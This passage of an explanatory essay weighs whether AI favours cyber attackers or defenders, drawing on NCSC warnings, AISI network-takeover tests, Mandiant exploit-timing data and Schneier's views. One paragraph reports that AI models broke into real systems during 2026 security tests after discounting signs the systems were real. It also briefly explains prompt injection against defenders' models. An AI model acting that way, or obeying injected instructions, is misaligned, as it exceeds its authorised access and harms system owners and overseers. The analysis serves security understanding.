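Chuvakin's argument received some support on November 24, 2026, from a source with no security products to sell. Three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson quotes them as saying that attackers had become faster and more persistent at low cost, using the new frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The effects ranged from outages to intruders gaining control of systems. But none of the weaknesses exploited was new, and the officials wrote that good practice could prevent "nearly everything the NCSC has seen".

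The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made the same argument three weeks earlier. He expected far more incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws at enormous scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The officials' later post gave an example similar to Chuvakin's remarks on luck-based security, saying that a forgotten key that once went unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

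The officials' standard of good practice is demanding. It includes "zero trust", in which a network checks every request, even from users and machines already inside it. Many organisations that patch regularly and use strong passwords do not have this, so "basic security" is a somewhat misleading name for what would have stopped these attacks.

The officials also wrote in the post that the tools inside these frameworks offer "no new capability" to a typical attacker, but that the frameworks bring "an uplift in capability". These statements can both be true because criminals could already get every tool, but a person using them by hand gets tired, overlooks things and has to learn from mistakes. The frameworks search exhaustively and adjust at once when something fails. To a specialist, this looks like a faster version of a familiar attack, but a small firm may be facing a persistent and competent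 attacker for the first time.

### What investigators can and cannot see

All these observers see only part of what attackers do. AI companies can study requests to their own models, which is how Anthropic reconstructed the espionage campaign, but they cannot see how attackers use models running on other machines. ITPro reports that a Chinese-linked group behind intrusions at US medical facilities ran a model on cloud systems it had broken into. As attackers move to open models, the AI companies' records will cover less of their activity.

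Investigators who respond to break-ins can study only the attacks that somebody noticed. The current frameworks are easy to notice because, as GTIG found, they "trade stealth for velocity" and leave a great deal of suspicious traffic. An attacker who used AI quietly would be much less likely to appear in the reports. GTIG found both exploit_agent and the reconnaissance system on servers that their operators had left exposed, so some of the most detailed evidence comes from careless criminals. Investigators may also miss AI's part in the attacks they do study, since they can't tell from a fluent phishing message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

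Marketing also leads to exaggeration. Hutchins describes researchers who privately disagreed with how their companies' marketing departments had presented their work. Claims also differ because people define AI use differently. In September John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", while Hutchins wrote the same month that most were not adopting generative AI. Hultquist's statement covers a criminal who asks a chatbot to translate an email, whereas Hutchins is looking for AI that runs the attack. By November the FBI, CrowdStrike and the NCSC had all reported attackers using agents, so Hutchins's description of such attacks as "extremely rare" looked outdated. However, the NCSC officials gave no count of incidents, so their "marked rise" does not meet the standard of evidence that Chuvakin sets for vendors.

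### Where the evidence strains Chuvakin's claim

Up to November 2026, investigators saw attackers mostly use old techniques on old weaknesses, only faster, which fits Chuvakin's description. His remark that AI will find nothing in an application with no obvious holes is harder to defend.

A week after the officials' post, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), prompted by a new AISI test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had built the network to follow many recommended practices and had not deliberately planted a route for an attacker. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven attempts that ran to completion, and the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.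 AISI had switched off the models' usual safeguards on what they will do for users.

Given these figures, Hutchins's argument about cost no longer holds. His lowest estimate for a successful attack on a network that AISI had made vulnerable on purpose was almost fifty times higher. The figures also suggest that whether a hole is "obvious" now depends on which model is used to find it. However, the network had no security team, and AISI had given the models more internal access than it intended. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks, particularly those that fall short of its security standards.

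Zero-days are another problem for advice that relies on prompt patching. In May 2026, *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reported the first case in which GTIG believed a criminal had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August, compared with about 11 per month earlier in the year and 8 per month in 2025. One high month is weak evidence, and the count does not show how many of the zero-days AI helped find. If the rise continues, though, limiting what an intruder can reach will matter more than having no known flaws.

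Chuvakin also ranked a future "Bad AI" below acceleration as a fear. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests in summer 2026, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged its own models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted signs that the systems were real. "Bad AI" is therefore less remote than Chuvakin's ranking implied, though good basic security would have stopped most of these break-ins too.

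The claim that AI only speeds up familiar attacks may also stop being true. Some of the attackers that the NCSC described in November used cheap open models, while the models that beat AISI's network were among the most advanced available. KBY Technologies reports that open models are four to six months behind the leading ones, and that the NCSC expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027.

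## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Chuvakin thinks AI will help defenders more than attackers in the long term. At the RSA Conference in March 2026, he told Witts that he had heard the idea from Phil Venables, the former Google Cloud CISO who built the office where Chuvakin works. He was "a bit of a skeptic" at first, but became convinced because defenders have more data. He called the view "somewhat unpopular", since people reply that they can get a language model to hack.

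He had changed his mind by May 2024, almost two years earlier, when IT Brew's *RSA 2024* (2024) quoted him as saying that "whoever has more data wins in the long term". The notes for an older podcast episode with Venables, *EP135 AI and Security*, include a question about whether attackers would adopt AI faster because they have fewer rules. That fits the scepticism he remembers, but a host's question does not prove he held that view. He had accepted Venables's idea well before Anthropic reported an espionage campaign run mostly by AI, and he still held it four months after that report.

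### The argument from data

Chuvakin told IT Brew that defenders know more than attackers do about their own systems, including how they are configured and what is happening in them, and that AI benefits from this kind of knowledge. He has not explained how having this data would lead to defenders winning. Two Google executives have given fuller versions of the argument, which may differ from his.

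Google Cloud's *Using AI to reverse the “defender’s dilemma”* explains what the industry means by that term. Attackers can choose among many targets and need to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. If a company's defences stop 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping a hundred in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. AI makes this worse by reducing the effort each attempt takes.

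Venables told Cybersecurity Dive in early 2024 that AI could reverse the dilemma. He said a company can train a general model further on its own data until it becomes a "perfect assistant" for that one environment, while an attacker's model has to work against everybody. He added that an attacker who had all of the company's data would have no need to attack. He expected defenders to have a significant advantage in the next three to five years. His counterpart at Amazon's cloud business, Chris Betz, thought it was too early to say who would benefit.

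Francis deSouza, who runs Google's security products, gives the company's current version of the argument in *How AI leverages deep context as the defender's advantage* (2026). He argues that attackers can only probe from outside, while defenders know where everything is, how each application behaves and which team owns it. For example, a clerk's laptop at the food wholesaler might start copying customer files at three in the morning. A model with access to the staff calendar and the list of servers could detect that the clerk is on holiday and that the files are valuable, and cut the laptop off. The same information could help it find the few vulnerabilities, among thousands of known ones, on machines that anyone on the internet can reach.

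deSouza's evidence is thin. He reports that the bank Morgan Stanley cut its average time to detect threats by 99.9%, from 45 minutes to 90 seconds or less. A fall from 45 minutes to 90 seconds is about 97%, and a 99.9% cut would leave under three seconds, so the two figures may measure different things. He also presents a fall in the time between an attack's first and second stages, from eight hours to 22 seconds, as an example of AI agents speeding up attacks. The number comes from Mandiant, which explains it differently. According to Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the criminals who break in now often install the tools of a partner group during the first infection, so the partner can start at once. deSouza's article is also an advertisement for Google AI Threat Defense, and it ends with "Fight AI with AI", the slogan Chuvakin had mocked in 2023.

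Defenders also have less usable data than the argument requires. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes routers and similar devices that companies install and forget, and that cannot run EDR software. Intruders using one hidden program, BRICKSTORM, stayed for an average of 393 days, but companies commonly delete their logs after 90, which leaves a model no older logs to learn from. In 48% of the break-ins Mandiant investigated during 2025, the victim first heard about the problem from someone else, and in 14% of all cases it heard from the attackers. The records that do exist may be messy. Notes for an October 2025 episode of the Cloud Security Podcast say that many people believe AI can fix a security team's messy data, and list this as a topic for the guest.

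Attackers can acquire some of the data too. Splunk, which sells security software, argues in *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics* that AI agents can do much deeper reconnaissance than is practical for people, which narrows the defenders' advantage in knowledge. Intruders also steal data. Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers targeting software companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code, which could help them find new vulnerabilities. Venables is right that an attacker with all of a company's data has already won, but an attacker may need only one password from an internal document to succeed.

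A defender's model also has to read material that attackers can write, such as incoming emails. Attackers can hide instructions in that material for the model to follow, which is called prompt injection. Schneier wrote in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* in April 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone would ever solve this problem.

Finally, defenders must be able to act on what they know. Mistakes do them more harm than they do attackers, whose agents can guess wrong a hundred times with little consequence, because a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down the invoice server stops the business. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve important actions. Chuvakin used to recommend this, but told Witts that he had become much less keen on it after writing an app for his podcast. The app was right 85% of the time, and checking its answers wore him out within about a day.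 He now reserves human approval for rare, critical decisions where an expert is available. Defenders who do the same can respond faster, but they have to trust the model with more of the routine decisions.

### Schneier's answers to Chuvakin

Bruce Schneier makes a similar forecast for different reasons. In a Cloud Security Podcast interview released on December 15, 2025, Chuvakin asked him whether attackers or defenders would gain. Schneier predicted an arms race lasting several years. He said attackers benefit more at first because the world is full of old, vulnerable code and because they have no bureaucracy or procurement to slow them down. He also said he had not yet seen good defensive AI tools.

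He thought AI would probably help defenders more in the long term, because a flaw is gone for good once a defender fixes it, while an attacker has to keep finding new ones. He also imagined software makers building AI vulnerability finders into their programming tools, so that most flaws would never reach customers. This argument could hold even if Chuvakin's failed, because it does not depend on defenders having more data.

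It depends on new code being better than old code. If programmers add flaws as fast as AI removes them, the total won't fall. In his April essay, Schneier wrote that AI-written programs were generally full of vulnerabilities, although the models were improving. He thought reliable, secure code from AI would give defenders an enormous advantage.

At the 2024 RSA Conference, Schneier believed AI would help defence more in the near term, and said of the long term, "No idea". By October 2025 he had changed his view. Schneier (2025), in *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*, endorsed a forecast by Miessler, another security writer, that attackers would lead for three to five years. Miessler expected defenders to win later, for a reason close to Chuvakin's. He thought the side that best understood the target would win, but that language models could not yet handle the context of a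 whole company.

Chuvakin asked Schneier whether people were more willing to be compromised than to pay for defences that match attackers' speed, and remarked that people think getting hacked is cheaper. Schneier agreed and blamed economics, saying that much of the damage from a break-in falls on others and that companies care most about their next quarter.

Suppose, for example, that better defences would cost the wholesaler €100,000 a year and cut its yearly chance of a break-in from 20% to 5%. A break-in costs the firm €500,000 and its customers and suppliers another €500,000. The defences would save the firm an average of €75,000 a year, so it does not buy them, even though they would save the firm, its customers and its suppliers €150,000 in total. Schneier's remedy is to make companies bear the full cost of break-ins. AI could also make the defences worth buying for the firm without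 that remedy. If it doubled the yearly chance of a break-in to 40% without the defences and 10% with them, they would save the firm an average of €150,000 a year.

### Faster discovery and slow repair

The argument against Chuvakin's view became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find vulnerabilities in operating systems and internet infrastructure that thousands of developers had missed, and turn them into working exploits without expert guidance. Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies so they could scan and repair their own software.

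Both sides can use such a model, but AI may speed up the search for flaws more than it speeds up repairs. Suppose attackers used to need 20 days to turn a new update into an exploit, and the wholesaler took 30 days to install it. The wholesaler was exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the wholesaler's to 20, the wholesaler is exposed for 19 days, even though it installs the update sooner.

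Many organisations are slow to patch, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Mean Time to Breach* contrasts attackers who work in minutes with defenders who take days. It cites a survey by Automox, which sells patching software, in which half of organisations took five or more days to patch or could not say how long it took. The survey does not show how AI has changed this, and its result is harder to interpret because it combines organisations that were slow with those that could not say.

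Attackers can also get more use out of the same work than defenders can. Schneier pointed out in the April essay that an attacker can find one flaw in a common product and use it against many targets, while fixing it may require many companies to cooperate. Defenders can divide the work of searching for flaws by sharing what they find, but each customer still has to install the update.

### What a negative time to exploit means

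*M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's Mandiant, gives an average time to exploit of 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. Time to exploit is the number of days from the software maker's release of a fix to attackers' first use of the flaw, so a zero-day first used ten days before the fix counts as −10. If attackers first exploited one flaw 40 days before its fix, another 5 days after and a third 14 days after, the average would be −7 days, even though they exploited two of the three only after the fix came out.

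The average does not mean that patching has become useless, because it covers only flaws that attackers exploited and depends heavily on how early or late the extreme cases were. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that the average was still plus five days in 2023, even though attackers had used 97 of that year's 138 exploited flaws before a fix existed.

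Patching quickly can help even against a flaw that began as a zero-day. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the fix, and three more did so afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Customers who updated promptly could have avoided attacks by the later three.

The figures are weak evidence about AI. Most of the fall, from 63 days to 5, had happened by 2023, before there was much sign of criminals using AI to write exploits. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 to be the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

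They do show where AI could help defenders most. Patching can prevent a zero-day attack only if defenders find the flaw first. Software makers are well placed to find it, because they have the source code and know how the program should behave. Chuvakin's argument from data is stronger for them than for the wholesaler. It is weaker for open-source software, whose code attackers can read too. Schneier expected that AI would soon find flaws in commercial products without the source code, which would further reduce the makers' advantage.

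### Systems that nobody can patch quickly

Slow repair matters more for some systems than for others. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan call Mythos a real but incremental step and do not expect a permanent advantage for either side. They expect defenders to win "eventually, probably", especially with phones, web browsers and major internet services, whose makers can test and release fixes quickly.

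Industrial equipment and internet-connected appliances are harder to protect because owners rarely update them. Schneier and Raghavan recommend putting them behind strict, regularly updated firewalls. In large cloud systems, thousands of services interact, so it is hard to tell whether an apparent flaw is real, and defenders can waste time on false alarms. Schneier and Raghavan warn of perhaps "a few years of constant hacks" before software makers get used to patching continuously.

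AI could shorten the delay for ordinary business software. Schneier suggested that AI could first test each update on a copy of the company's systems to see whether it breaks anything. In the notes for Schneier's episode, *Rewiring Democracy & Hacking Trust*, the podcast hosts ask more bluntly whether fast patching without humans would ever work for most organisations. If it does, much of the argument that AI favours attackers disappears, but otherwise attackers will concentrate on the systems that owners update last.

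### Who gets the best models

Restricting access to Mythos gave some defenders a head start, but it may have been short. In May 2026, Schneier wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, comparable to Mythos. He also wrote that the company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

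A head start is useful only if customers install the fixes before attackers get similar models. Open models trail the leading ones by a few months, which is plenty of time to fix a web browser but not a factory control system that is updated once a year. Software makers also have to use that time, and most smaller firms lacked the access to Mythos that the selected companies had.

### What would count for or against the claim

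Chuvakin gives no measure of success. He also gives no date for his long term, so he could attribute any number of bad years to the short term. Other forecasts are more specific about timing. Venables's can be tested between 2027 and 2029, and the one Schneier endorsed implies that defenders should take the lead between 2028 and 2030, though less advanced security teams would take much longer.

Venables also said he would look first for more productive security teams, wider monitoring with the same staff and tools, and quicker resolution of new threats. Fewer attacks and incidents should follow. The early signs alone are not enough to show that AI helps defenders more, because a security team could become twice as productive and still fall behind if attackers improved faster.

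The best evidence for Chuvakin's forecast would be several years in which similar organisations suffered fewer break-ins and smaller losses while attackers kept using capable AI. Fewer zero-day attacks would also support it, particularly if software makers were finding more of the flaws first. To support his reason for the forecast, researchers would need to show that companies whose AI can use their own data do better than similar companies using the same models without that access. Without that comparison, the improvement might be due to safer code, as Schneier expects.

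If break-ins kept rising into the 2030s, after most defenders had good models and automatic patching, that would count strongly against Chuvakin's view. So would evidence that attackers' agents learn enough about a network within minutes to cancel the owner's advantage.

Mandiant found that victims detected 52% of break-ins themselves in 2025, up from 43% in 2024, but the median time before anyone discovered an intruder rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant links the longer delay to spies and to North Koreans who get hired under false identities, so it may have little to do with AI.
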